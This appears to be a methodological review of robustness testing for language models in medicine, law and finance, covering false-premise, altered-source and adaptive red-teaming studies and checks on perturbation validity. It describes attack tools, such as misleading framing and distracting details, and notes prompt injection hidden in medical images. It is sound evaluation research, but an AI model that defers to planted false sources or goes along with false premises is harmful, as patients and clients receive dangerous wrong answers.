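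That second prompt is closer to a test of irrelevant details. The study also has no version with a true or neutral sentence in the same position, so it can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of extra text. A team that copies the design should add such a version and have an expert choose claims that are relevant to the answer. The team should also test the claims without the note, since users rarely label their own misconceptions as unsupported.

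Lay terms had a small effect overall, but they caused some individual failures. In a question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the program replaced the names of laboratory tests. This made it harder to connect the question with the answer options, and two of the four models switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

### False premises in patients' questions

Patients often build a misconception into a question without knowing it. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose mother has advanced lymphoma. Friends have said that she will get no treatment because of the late stage, and the user asks what to expect. One model's answer described end-of-life care. It should have included the fact that doctors can treat lymphoma even at an advanced stage and sometimes cure it.

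To test this systematically, they collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had a language model write patients' questions based on them. The same model then answered each question, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer corrected the myth. The team ran this process with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept only questions that the answering model failed completely. Cancer specialists reviewed 888 of them and rejected about a third. Some of the rejected questions left out an important fact, such as the patient's age. In others, the supposed correction contradicted a treatment already under way.

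On the remaining 585 questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected the false premise 27.2% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.8% and GPT-4o 5.8%. A system in which several models played doctors and discussed the case managed only 2.2%.

These figures are low partly because the test includes only questions that at least one of the models had already failed. This probably lowered GPT-4o's score the most, since just over half of the questions generated came from its own failures. The questions that GPT-4o had written and failed give a fairer estimate for Gemini, which fully corrected the false premise about as often as it missed it entirely. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and most from 2024 or earlier.

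Some of the questions are debatable too. In one, a user asks how often a brother with melanoma should have his skin examined. The expected correction is that melanoma can also develop in places such as the eyes, but the user hadn't denied this.

The study is still good evidence that a model's general quality is a poor predictor of how well it corrects false premises. In a separate comparison, three cancer specialists rated answers to 25 real patients' questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for licensed social workers, but it corrected only 15.4% of the false premises in the main test.

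A test set that contains only false premises has the same weakness as a set of invariance tests. A model that objects to every premise would pass it. Each dosing prompt with the false premise "since the maximum is 600 mg" should have a counterpart with the correct figure, "since the maximum is 500 mg", which the model should answer without objecting.

### Altered sources in law and medicine

Models often answer from documents that a search program has found, and those documents can be wrong. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of such errors in law and medicine. For law, they had a language model write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing or correcting it. For medicine, they used MedQA with background texts written by a language model.

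Each model answered the questions without documents, with the original documents and with altered ones. A language model made the alterations, using four matched strategies:

- In law, it changed the dates when a rule applied. In medicine, it changed symptoms or test results.
- In law, it changed whom or what a rule covered. In medicine, it changed facts about the patient that affect the choice of treatment.
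- In law, it changed how two provisions relate. In medicine, it changed the account of how a disease works.
- In both domains, it added side information that suggests a wrong reading.

The instructions warned the models that the documents might be incomplete or misleading. These are the accuracies for four of the seven models:

| Model | Law: no documents | Law: original | Law: altered | Medicine: no documents | Medicine: original | Medicine: altered |
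|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

Guessing would give 25%, so most of these models did worse than chance with altered documents. The documents led them to particular wrong answers.

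Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer too much to official-looking text, especially in law and especially when they are large. The legal half of the experiment only weakly supports this, because it's unclear that the models were wrong. The team designed the questions so that nobody could answer them without the source documents, and then changed the documents. In one case, they raised the amount at which the European Commission must notify the Council from 2,800 million to 2,900 million ECU, the currency unit before the euro. A model that has only the altered text can hardly be expected to know the old figure, but the test penalises it for using the new one.

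This also offers a simpler explanation for the finding about size. GPT-OSS 120B did better than Qwen3 8B with the original legal documents and worse with the altered ones, as one would expect from a model that reads documents more accurately.

The comparison between domains is also mixed. With altered documents, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law. The drop from original to altered documents was larger in law for six of the seven, but the original documents had also helped much more in law, so scores had more room to drop. The alterations were also not equally strong in the two domains. By the team's own measures, the legal texts kept more of their vocabulary but had more of their content rearranged. Three language models checked a sample of the original legal questions, but the paper reports no human check of the altered documents.

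The medical results are easier to interpret because the question itself still describes the patient, which gives the model some information to work from. If the altered texts were sound, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall from 89.7% to 18.8% shows a serious weakness. The experiment also varied the share of passages altered. With a fifth of them changed, GPT-OSS 20B scored 65.2% in medicine and 35.7% in law, down from 82.9% and 88.4% with the original documents. A few bad passages among many good ones can therefore cause much of the drop in scores.

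A tester can avoid the dispute over the right answer by keeping the true source in the prompt and stating that it applies. In the dosing prompt, the tester could quote the hospital's rule of 10 mg per kg, state that it applies, and add a page from elsewhere that gives 20 mg per kg. The expected dose for a 20 kg patient is then clearly 200 mg.

### Removing a needed fact

Removing the weight from the dosing prompt can make the test score misleading. The prompt still describes a six-year-old, and many six-year-olds weigh about 20 kg. A model that uses this weight without stating it will answer "200 mg", the same answer as for the source prompt. A scoring program that looks for "200 mg" would count this dangerous guess as a success.

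Prompts in other domains can also leave out information the model needs. Someone may ask how long they have to bring a claim but not name the country, or ask why a program crashes but not include the error message. The tester should check that the rest of the prompt doesn't reveal the missing fact. For example, a price in yen may give the model good reason to assume Japanese law.

*FinTrust* (2025) tested models on finance questions that were unanswerable because their context was missing or irrelevant. A language model graded the responses from 1 to 6. GPT-4.1 averaged 5.87 on answerable questions and 3.86 on unanswerable ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 5.81 to 3.09. All eight models with results scored lower on the unanswerable questions. The grading model used different instructions for the two kinds of question, which may explain part of the gap.

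More recent models still have the problem. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of financial questions that leave something unspecified, analyses 126 answers per model in which the figure wasn't the quantity the user had asked for. Seven models were wrong in 69% to 90% of these cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 30%. These results suggest that a current model may give an accurate figure for the wrong thing, which a hurried reader could easily miss. The percentages aren't general error rates, because the cases come from a narrow part of the study.

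Tests of missing facts should also include prompts that lack only an unnecessary detail, because a model that always asks for more information would otherwise pass them all. For example, if the tester deletes only "in a hospital ward", the model should answer without asking where the patient is.

### An audit by adaptive search

All the rules so far are fixed before the test begins. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) instead audited 16 models with a program that searches for failures by choosing each new change based on how the model responded. They call this dynamic red-teaming, from the security term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

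They started with MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly, and drew 100 of these for each model. An attacking program, itself based on a language model, could change them with six tools:

| Tool | What it does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with one such as "none of the options are correct" | Changes |
| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which drug is *not* the best choice | Changes |
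| Impossible value | Inserts a value such as a body temperature of 48°C, and adds an option saying that the text contains false information | Changes |
| More options | Adds plausible wrong options | Stays the same |
| Distracting story | Adds irrelevant details, such as a relative's diagnosis | Stays the same |
| Misleading framing | Suggests that colleagues, local policy or the patient favour a wrong answer | Stays the same |

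The program had up to five rounds per question. It received the model's earlier answers, avoided combinations that had already failed and stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. For the median model, 94% of the initially correct answers became wrong at some point. The most resistant model, o4-mini, gave a wrong answer on 69% of its questions.

The 94% counts a failure on any of the altered versions, so it doesn't give the failure rate for a particular change. A model that had an independent 30% chance of failing each of five altered versions would have an 83% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). The result also combines very different tests. Inverting the question was the most effective single tool, with an average failure rate of 60%, but it tests careful reading more than resistance to distraction. The paper describes the misleading framing as highly effective on MedQA in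 its results section but as ineffective in its discussion.

Faulty questions cause more trouble in a search than in an ordinary test. Physicians judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, but only 86% of those with extra options. If 5% of altered questions made a good answer look wrong, a perfect model would fail 5% of the time on a single try and 23% of the time over five tries. Pan and colleagues had the attacking program check its own questions, but a search that stops at the first failure will tend to stop at any fault the check misses.

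The second part of the audit avoids the problem of repeated tries by rewriting each prompt only once. It used 192 open-ended HealthBench cases, for which physicians had written criteria such as "refer to the emergency department". The attacking program picked a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the prompt to make the model violate it. The six best models violated the chosen criterion in 76% of cases on average. Physicians judged 92% to 97% of the rewritten prompts valid, depending on the tool, and the automatic judge agreed with physicians on about 96% of a sample. These results are stronger evidence of a real weakness, although violating one selected criterion is a narrower failure than giving a wrong answer overall. The newest models in the audit date from mid-2025.

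### Choosing between fixed rules and adaptive search

Fixed rules apply the same change to every source prompt, which shows how often that change causes a failure, but they miss any change that nobody thought to include. An adaptive search can reveal that two harmless-looking changes cause a failure together, but it then moves on to the next question, so it doesn't show how common that failure is. Its range also depends on its tools, which Pan and colleagues limited to six.

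Tests that use fixed rules are easier to repeat, because a team can run the same prompts on last month's model and this month's and compare the results. An adaptive search gives each model different prompts, and repeating the search on the same model may change them again, though using new prompts does rule out memorised answers. Saving every prompt makes the failures repeatable, but those prompts were chosen to make one model fail and may be unfair in a comparison with others.

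Fixed rules are preferable in a specialised domain mainly because they give control over the expected answer. Code that changes the weight in a dosing prompt also calculates the new dose, but when a language model rewrites a medical case, someone has to check whether the original answer is still correct. Pan and colleagues reduced the risk of altering the correct answer by forbidding combinations such as inversion with negation, and by starting each round from the original question so that changes couldn't accumulate. A team that lets its attacking program write freely needs an expert to read the failures.

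The methods work well in sequence. The audit cost about $8 to $12 per 100 MedQA questions, so a team can afford to search first and then turn what it finds into fixed rules. Suppose a search reveals that a model gives a child 500 mg when the prompt mentions that the previous patient got 500 mg. Once an expert confirms that the previous patient's dose is irrelevant, the tester writes a rule that adds such a sentence to all 120 dosing prompts, for which the program already has the correct doses.

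## Checking that a perturbation does what its rule claims

A rule can work on the ten prompts that an expert looked at and still cause false alarms on the next thousand.

A team can check a rule in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Read the rule and look for prompts in which it would change the correct answer.
2. Run it on a few prompts for which someone has already written down the right result.
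3. Filter the perturbed prompts automatically.
4. Have people answer a sample of them without seeing the expected answers.
5. Accept the rule, repair it or drop it.

### False alarms in the LLMorph study

Cho and colleagues measured how often the test, rather than the model, is at fault. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 relations from them. Their tool, LLMorph, implements 36 of these. It uses code for simple changes, such as typing errors, and an open language model called Hermes 2 for harder ones, such as paraphrases. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 itself. The tests covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

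The models failed 18% of the tests on average. GPT-4 failed 14% and Hermes 2 failed 21%, but failure rates varied far more by relation, from 0% to 80%.

Three of the researchers then divided up 967 of the failures (937 according to the paper's introduction), read them, and judged 62% to be real. They had picked three failures for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely fails counts as much as one that often does, and 62% only approximates the share of all failures that were real. This suggests a true failure rate of roughly 11% instead of 18%.

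The rest were false alarms, which Cho and colleagues sorted by cause:

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Faulty input change | The rule changed the prompt too much for "same answer" or too little for "different answer". One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". |
| Faulty comparison of answers | The program misjudged whether two answers meant the same thing. |
| Unrecognised "unknown" | Both answers said that the passage didn't contain the information, but in different words. |
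| Several correct answers | The model called Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and his "successor" in the other. |
| Relation makes no sense for the input | This happened only once. |
| Other | For example, the model returned nothing. |

Faulty input changes were the most common cause of false alarms. Comparing answers also caused them when the model could reply freely. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from answers that meant "unknown". Deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no comparison problems, because the model had to choose one of three labels.

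In earlier studies of language software, false alarms made up between 0% and 57% of failures, so LLMorph's rate isn't unusual. The tests also missed errors. In about 27% of them, the two answers matched as required even though the answer to the source prompt was wrong. In another 11%, the test failed although the source answer was right. Cho and colleagues treat these as errors that a check of the source answers would miss. But some are probably false alarms, because a faulty perturbation of a question that the model had answered correctly would give the same result.

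### Why repeating a failure proves little

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so it's natural to rerun a failed test and trust the failure if it recurs. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests until each had been run ten times, and 28% failed every time.

Among the failures that people had checked, 21% of the real ones and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. If 62% of all failures are real, about 60% of those that recur in all ten runs are real, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about whether a test was valid by running it ten times.

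The figure was much higher for false alarms caused by a faulty input change, of which 46% recurred every time. Rerunning a faulty prompt does not correct it. Suppose a typing error turns "20 kg" into "30 kg" in the dosing prompt. A good model will answer 300 mg every time, but the program will still check for 200 mg, so a more reliable model will fail this test more consistently.

Repetition does help identify false alarms caused by faulty comparisons. At most 11% of them recurred in all ten runs, because the model's wording varied and the program sometimes recognised the new wording as equivalent.

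### Reading the rule

The person reviewing a rule should try to think of a prompt in which the change alters the correct answer. For example, the rule "move the patient's details to the end of the prompt" might fail on a prompt with two patients, because "the child" then refers to the wrong one. If the reviewer finds such a case in a few minutes, the program will probably produce more, and the rule needs a condition that excludes them.

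The expected behaviour also needs checking. Zheng and colleagues warn that a relation that is too strict produces false alarms, while one that is too loose misses real failures. For a paraphrase of the dosing prompt, requiring the model to repeat its answer word for word is too strict. Requiring only that it give a dose in mg is too loose, because an overdose would pass.

Language models can write candidate relations, but using them makes the review more important. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which ChatGPT proposed relations for nine programs, and many of the relations were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. In a later experiment on 37 programs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed correct relations that human testers had overlooked, but also plausible ones that were incorrect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the hard part may move from writing relations to validating them.

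Better instructions seem to help. In one method, applied to a program used in nuclear safety design, the model checked its own proposals and then revised them after expert feedback. The method recovered all 44 relations that experts had identified and found 24 more. That result includes the experts' corrections, so it doesn't show that a team can skip expert feedback.

### Trying the rule on known cases

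A perturbation rule is a piece of software, or an instruction to one, so it should have tests of its own. The tester picks prompts that are likely to cause trouble and writes down what the rule should do with each:

| Rule | Known case | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Add typing errors | "weighs 20 kg" | The number and unit stay intact |
| Replace words with synonyms | "the odd numbers in the list" | "odd" stays |
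| Swap neighbouring words | "identify non-prime numbers" | "non-prime" stays in one piece |
| Change the weight | From 20 to 64 kg | The expected dose becomes 500 mg |
| Delete the weight | "weighs 20 kg (44 lb)" | Both figures disappear |

The tool in *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) perturbs descriptions of programming problems, and two of its rules made errors. The synonym rule replaced "odd", as in odd and even numbers, with "queer". Another rule split "non-prime" at the hyphen and swapped "non" with "identify".

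### Exact checks

Once a rule passes its known cases, a program can check every prompt it produces. Simple filters are the most dependable. For an invariance test, the program extracts the numbers, units, names and words such as "not", "never" and "unless" from the original and perturbed prompts and confirms that they match. For a test that changes the weight, everything else must match.

Comparing only the numbers in the original and perturbed prompts can miss a change in meaning. "10 mg per kg, up to a maximum of 500 mg" and "500 mg per kg, up to a maximum of 10 mg" contain the same numbers and units but describe very different dosing rules. The program should read each number together with its role (weight, rate or maximum) and recalculate the dose from the perturbed text. If the result differs from the stored answer, the perturbed prompt or the stored answer is wrong.

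This check can fail if a paraphrase expresses a role in words that the program doesn't recognise. The program should then set the prompt aside for a person to read.

### Why sentence similarity misses a changed dose

Many tools accept a perturbed prompt if it is similar enough to the source prompt. A very simple measure counts how often each word occurs in each prompt and calculates the cosine between the two lists of counts. The dosing prompt from the section on templates has 35 words, and the squares of its word counts add up to 57. If a faulty rule changes "10 mg per kg" to "100 mg per kg", only one word differs, and the similarity is:

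56/57 = 0.98

The correct dose for the 20 kg child has meanwhile risen from 200 to 500 mg. Suppose a paraphrase instead replaces the last sentence with "How many mg should the child receive at one time?" The correct dose stays at 200 mg, but the similarity falls to 0.88. A filter that requires a similarity of at least 0.9 would discard this harmless paraphrase while keeping the dangerous change.

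Modern measures compare vectors that represent meaning, but they have a similar weakness. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons. Most of the words in the two texts are the same, so one changed word barely changes the average. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors. In the language model BERT, "reject" and "accept" have a cosine similarity of 0.846, and the names "Tom" and "Jack" have one of 0.978.

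Similarity measures that match words one by one can also miss an added negation. Suppose a rule changes "I like the movie, though I did not watch it at cinema" to "I do not like the movie, though I did not watch it at cinema". The measure can match the new "not" with the one already there, so the similarity score stays high even though the opinion has reversed.

### AEON's two scores

AEON is a filter that Huang and colleagues designed to reduce these problems. Its score for meaning compares the whole texts, but also compares each changed word together with two words on either side:

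meaning = 0.1 × lowest local similarity + 0.2 × average local similarity + 0.7 × similarity of the whole texts

The naturalness score uses BERT's estimate of each word's probability when only that word is hidden. It combines the lowest probability, weighted 0.6, with the average, weighted 0.4.

AEON accepts a perturbed text only if it scores at least 0.21 for naturalness and meets a threshold for similarity in meaning to the original. The similarity threshold is 0.87 for sentiment, 0.90 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.91 for deciding whether two questions mean the same. In one film review, a rule had replaced "powerful" with "terrible". The result narrowly passed for naturalness, at 0.22, but scored only 0.58 for similarity, so AEON rejected it.

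Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 tests with four existing methods, including CheckList, to see whether the scores agree with human judgement. The models under test failed 3,262 of them. Three crowd workers read each of 500 failed tests, rated naturalness and sameness of meaning from 1 to 5, and did the task themselves. The meaning had changed too much in 71% of these tests and the text was unnatural in 57%, while only 15% had neither fault.

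In 44% of the failed tests, the workers' answer differed from the one the test expected, so the failure was a false alarm. That would be about 1,435 of the 3,262 failures. The paper gives 1,435 as the number of real errors, which appears to be a slip.

Filtering with AEON reduced the share of failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%, and the average rating for sameness of meaning rose from 2.6 to 3.4. Results on new tests might be worse, since Huang and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same human ratings.

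AEON could also miss the tenfold dose. A whole-prompt similarity of 0.98 would contribute 0.686 to the score. With one changed word, the local similarity would then have to be below about 0.75 to bring the total under 0.91. Two numbers in the same position in a sentence could easily score higher. A similarity filter is useful for finding garbled paraphrases, but it can't replace an exact check on the dose.

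### Entailment and language-model judges

An entailment filter uses a model to check whether one statement follows from another. It should run in both directions. "The child weighs at least 20 kg" follows from "The child weighs 20 kg", but the reverse isn't true, so checking only the first direction would miss the lost information. The filter works on statements, so the program has to compare the question at the end of the prompt another way.

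Such a filter should catch a changed negation or dose because the two versions contradict each other, but its accuracy depends on the model that runs it. The LLMorph tests included this task, and the three models' answers to the unaltered sentences disagreed with the dataset's labels about 29% of the time. The models were given no worked examples, and newer models may do better, but a team should measure its filter's error rate before relying on it.

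A language model can also judge a perturbed prompt directly. Dejl and Pearson (2026), in *EvalSense*, offer some evidence from a related task, scoring clinical notes that models wrote from doctor-patient conversations. They had a model alter the notes to three degrees: rewording only, small changes in content, and large changes in meaning. They then checked whether each scoring method scored the more heavily altered notes lower.

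Scores from language-model judges followed the degree of change closely, with average correlations between 0.92 and 0.999. The correlation was only 0.43 for BERTScore, which compares word vectors, and 0.05 for a measure based on overlapping pairs of words.

These figures support using language models over similarity scores, but they don't show that a judge can spot a single changed dose in an otherwise identical prompt. Ranking notes from reworded to badly wrong is an easier task, and the judges were scoring finished notes rather than test prompts.

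In the follow-up to GSM-Symbolic, two models disagreed widely about which of the added clauses were irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues recommend having several models, preferably from different families, check a relation independently, since related models may share the same mistakes. For the same reason, the model that wrote a paraphrase shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

A team can test its judge by planting faults. It takes 50 valid perturbed prompts and damages half of them by changing a dose, removing a "not" or deleting a condition. It then counts how many of the damaged prompts the judge rejects, and how many of the intact ones it rejects by mistake.

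### Having people answer without seeing the expected answer

People can judge validity most directly by doing the task. A reviewer reads the perturbed prompt without seeing the source prompt or the expected answer, and works out the dose. If the reviewer gets 500 mg and the expected answer is 200 mg, something is wrong. The reviewer should also be able to reply that a fact is missing or that several answers are acceptable.

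*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) includes an early version of this check. The paper introduced an attack that replaces words in a text until a model misclassifies it. Human judges classified a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, and the researchers calculated how often an original and its altered version received the same label. The judges also rated grammar from 1 to 5 and marked each altered sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to its original.

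*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues against asking people whether two sentences are similar, because they may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. It recommends asking them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that the change preserves the meaning, and accepting the change only if the average rating reaches a set minimum.

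Even the better question can miss a changed answer. Huang and colleagues examined 500 cases, and in 66 of them the workers rated the meaning as nearly the same even though their own answer differed from the expected one. Two experienced annotators had to recheck these. A small change in meaning can matter a lot to the task. A reviewer who has to calculate the dose is more likely to notice it than one who compares two paragraphs.

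Huang and colleagues also asked how difficult each decision was, which helps to separate faulty prompts from hard ones. If reviewers disagree about a prompt and find it difficult, the prompt may be valid but need a more qualified reviewer. Crowd workers with a university degree can judge film reviews, but a team testing questions about tax or drug doses needs reviewers who could answer the source prompts correctly.

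Human-written prompts need this review too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people altered film reviews by hand under strict instructions to keep the text valid, and a separate group judged the results alongside those of four automatic methods. Under similar constraints, the automatic changes were about as natural and grammatical as the human ones.

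### How many prompts to review

Suppose that the team reviews 60 randomly chosen prompts from one rule and finds three invalid. The observed share is 5%, but a sample of 60 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range. With an observed share p, a sample of n prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

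For p = 0.05 and n = 60, this gives about 1.7% to 13.7%. If the model then fails 8% of the tests, the review is too small to rule out that every failure is a false alarm. It's also possible that few are, since a model can pass an invalid test by luck or by ignoring the change.

With 30 invalid prompts out of 600, the interval would be about 3.5% to 7.0%, so invalid prompts alone would be unlikely to explain an 8% failure rate. If none of 60 reviewed prompts are invalid, the upper limit is still 6.0%. The formula assumes that the reviewed prompts are independent. If 15 of the 60 share a phrasing that the rule damages, they are closer to one observation than to 15.

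Reading only the failures takes less time. If the model fails 80 of 1,000 tests, an expert who reads all 80 knows how many are false alarms, with no sampling error. But this misses invalid tests that the model passes, for example by guessing a dose of 200 mg after a faulty rule has removed the child's weight. A team should therefore read the failures and a random sample of the passes.

False alarms matter more as models improve, so a test set that is good enough for a weaker model could be nearly useless for a stronger one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are invalid and always cause a failure. A model that fails 20% of the valid prompts has 190 real failures, so about 21% of its reported failures are false alarms. A model that fails only 2% of the valid prompts has 19 real failures, so about 72% of its reported failures are false alarms.

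### Accepting, repairing or dropping the rule

Teams should make this decision separately for each rule, because an average across rules can hide a very bad one. Chen and colleagues read every prompt their tool produced from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427 problems). They applied 18 kinds of change that most surveyed programmers considered realistic, and three combinations of these.

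Two of the researchers judged each prompt independently on two questions, then settled their disagreements. A change was *effective* if it was of the intended kind and affected only the ordinary-language part of the prompt. It was *natural* if the resulting prompt looked natural and could occur in practice. Of the 21 categories, 14 scored above 90% on both questions in both sets. Some of the others did much worse:

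| Change | Effective: HumanEval | Effective: MBPP | Natural: HumanEval | Natural: MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error on a nearby key | 97.0% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 97.6% | 98.1% | 68.3% | 76.4% |
| Active and passive exchanged | 82.3% | 99.5% | 67.1% | 67.9% |
| Synonym | 87.8% | 73.5% | 21.3% | 41.2% |
| Sentence rephrased | 51.2% | 80.8% | 85.4% | 81.0% |

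The rephrasing rule often changed the wording too little. In one case, it only removed "the" and a full stop. An invariance test with such a prompt is valid, but the tester learns almost nothing from it.

Neither question directly asks whether the correct program is still the same. Chen and colleagues recorded the change from "odd" to "queer" as effective but unnatural, although its main fault is that it makes it unclear which numbers the user wants. A team that copies their review should add a third question about whether the expected answer has changed.

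They repaired the faulty prompts by hand. In one, the tool had replaced "odd" with "queer", so they replaced "product" with "multiplication" instead. They then tested six open models that write code. On average, the share of problems the models solved on one attempt fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. With effects this small, a few faulty prompts in every hundred could have distorted the result.

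Repairing individual prompts works for a fixed set of tests. A team that generates new prompts for each round has to repair the rule, or the same faults will return. Repairing the rule is practical when the faults have a common cause that a program can recognise, such as typing errors in numbers. The team then needs to review a fresh sample of prompts from the repaired rule, because the rule will do well on the ones that guided the repair.

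When every fault has a different cause, it's better to drop the rule. This is likely when a rule applies a general thesaurus to medical or legal text, because each bad synonym needs its own exception.

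## Checking that a perturbed prompt could occur in the domain

A perturbed prompt can be clear and have the right expected answer, yet be something nobody would write. Suppose a rule gives the child's weight as "200 hectograms". That equals 20 kg, so the correct dose is still 200 mg. If a model fails 30% of such prompts, the failures are real, but a hospital can learn almost nothing from them about how the model would perform on its wards, because nurses don't weigh children in hectograms. The hospital might even reject the model in favour of one that does worse on ordinary prompts.

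The test lacks domain plausibility, meaning that its prompts could not occur in real work in the domain. Many popular perturbations have the same problem. Before building their tool for programming prompts, Chen and colleagues listed 25 kinds of change from earlier research and their own experience. They asked 52 people who had used language models to write code whether each change could occur in practice. Most said that seven of them could not. More than 70% rejected random character replacement ("func!ion") and three ways of scrambling the letters of a word, although earlier robustness studies had used all four.

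A realistic kind of change can still produce unrealistic prompts. The tool used only kinds of change that had passed the survey, but on average about 13% of its perturbed HumanEval prompts didn't look natural. A team therefore has to check the individual prompts as well as the kind of change.

### How many medical tests are plausible

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the medical robustness tests available up to 23 September 2025. A search of five databases and two preprint servers found 33 studies that met the review's criteria. Two physicians classified each study by whether a practising clinician could plausibly give a model such prompts in routine work. A prompt containing wrong information could still count as plausible, since real notes contain mistakes.

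Of the 33 studies, 11 qualified, 19 did not, and three contained both kinds of test. These proportions partly reflect the search terms, which included "adversarial", "red team" and "stress test" and so favoured studies of attacks.

Involving experts didn't guarantee a plausible test. Experts from the relevant field took part in 19 studies and helped design the test in 18 of them, but only eight of the 19 studies (42%) had plausible tests. Three of the other 14 studies (21%) did. With so few studies, this difference could easily be due to chance. Chang and colleagues recommend that experts take part throughout, from defining the problem to interpreting the results.

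### Three kinds of implausible test

The physicians sorted the 19 implausible studies into three groups, with a rule for each. The dosing prompts below show how the rules work:

| Kind | Rule | Implausible | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation (15 studies) | The prompt aims to deceive the model | "Explain why 300 mg is the correct dose" | "The handover note says 300 mg. Is that right?" |
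| Attribute mutation (1 study) | The test swaps a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex, for no clinical reason | "Now treat the boy as a girl" | "Correction: the patient is a girl. The admission form was wrong" |
| Workflow violation (3 studies) | The prompt takes a form that doesn't occur in clinical communication | The word "MASK" in square brackets replaces the weight | "Weight not documented" |

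In borderline cases, whether a prompt is plausible depends on how the false or missing information could have arisen. A patient may misremember a dose or a colleague may write down the wrong one, so a false figure is plausible if the user is trying to find out what is true. Missing information is plausible if the prompt uses the phrases clinicians use for it, such as "unknown" or "not available".

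The model should ask for the weight whether it is given as "MASK" or "not documented". But a model might treat "MASK" as a blank to fill in, because some language models learn by guessing hidden words. It could then fail the "MASK" test and still respond correctly when a real record lacks a weight.

### Problems with the rules

The rule against misrepresentation assumes that everyone who communicates with the system wants it to work. This is reasonable for nurses, but a patient may exaggerate symptoms to get a prescription, and an outsider may hide instructions in a file that the system will read. One study in the review tested instructions hidden in medical images. If a hospital's system accepts images from outside, such an attack could happen there, even though no clinician would attempt it.

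Some of the classifications are also hard to defend. The physicians put MedDistractQA under intentional misrepresentation, although it imitates stray remarks that transcription software can add to a patient's notes. They did the same with a study of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice. Neither situation requires anyone to deceive the model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements are partly subjective and their three-way classification is preliminary.

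The attribute mutation category is based on a single study. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) altered 200 medical cases to see whether clinically irrelevant details affect treatment decisions. In one case, a 58-year-old woman with bowel cancer writes that she nearly fainted and her husband caught her. In the altered version, the patient is a man and his wife caught him.

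The review's example of an implausible prompt, "Please swap the gender in the following text", was an instruction to the model that wrote the altered cases. The models under test received only an ordinary record of a male patient, and hospitals treat both men and women for bowel cancer. Gourabathina and colleagues had also excluded cases that involved pregnancy, menstruation or conditions specific to one sex.

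It's better to judge whether each prompt is plausible as the model receives it, then ask separately whether comparing the two prompts answers a useful question. If swapping an attribute were enough to make a test implausible, most templates would fail, because changing a child's weight from 20 to 24 kg is also a swap. Comparing prompts that differ only in gender is clearly useful, because a team needs such comparisons to find out whether its model treats men and women differently, whether or not any clinician would ask for the swap.

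### What MedPerturb found

Gourabathina and colleagues gave the cases to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They also recruited 36 medical students, three of whom read each case. The models and students answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed something like a test or a referral. The researchers report that changes in gender and writing style affected the models' decisions more than the students'.

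This finding is hard to interpret because it relies on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to an original case reveals about the answer to its altered version. Mutual information is low when answers change, but also when nearly all the answers are the same. If neither a model nor a group of students ever changed an answer, a model that recommended managing at home for 5% of patients would score 0.29 bits, while students who recommended it for 40% would score 0.97 bits. The models recommended home management for almost no patients and tests or referrals for almost all of them, so low scores on those two questions don't show that their decisions were unstable. Reporting how often each answer changed would have avoided this problem.

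Some of the altered writing styles are less plausible than the gender swap. In the "colourful" version of the cancer case, the patient writes that her husband had to catch her and "that's just woah!" In the "uncertain" version, she suggests low blood pressure as a cause and asks if she should drink water, neither of which was in the original. Adding uncertainty lengthened medical forum posts from an average of 164 words to 264. Gourabathina and colleagues used their own judgement of what patients might plausibly write to choose the styles, and they acknowledge that the wording may reflect the habits of the model that produced it.

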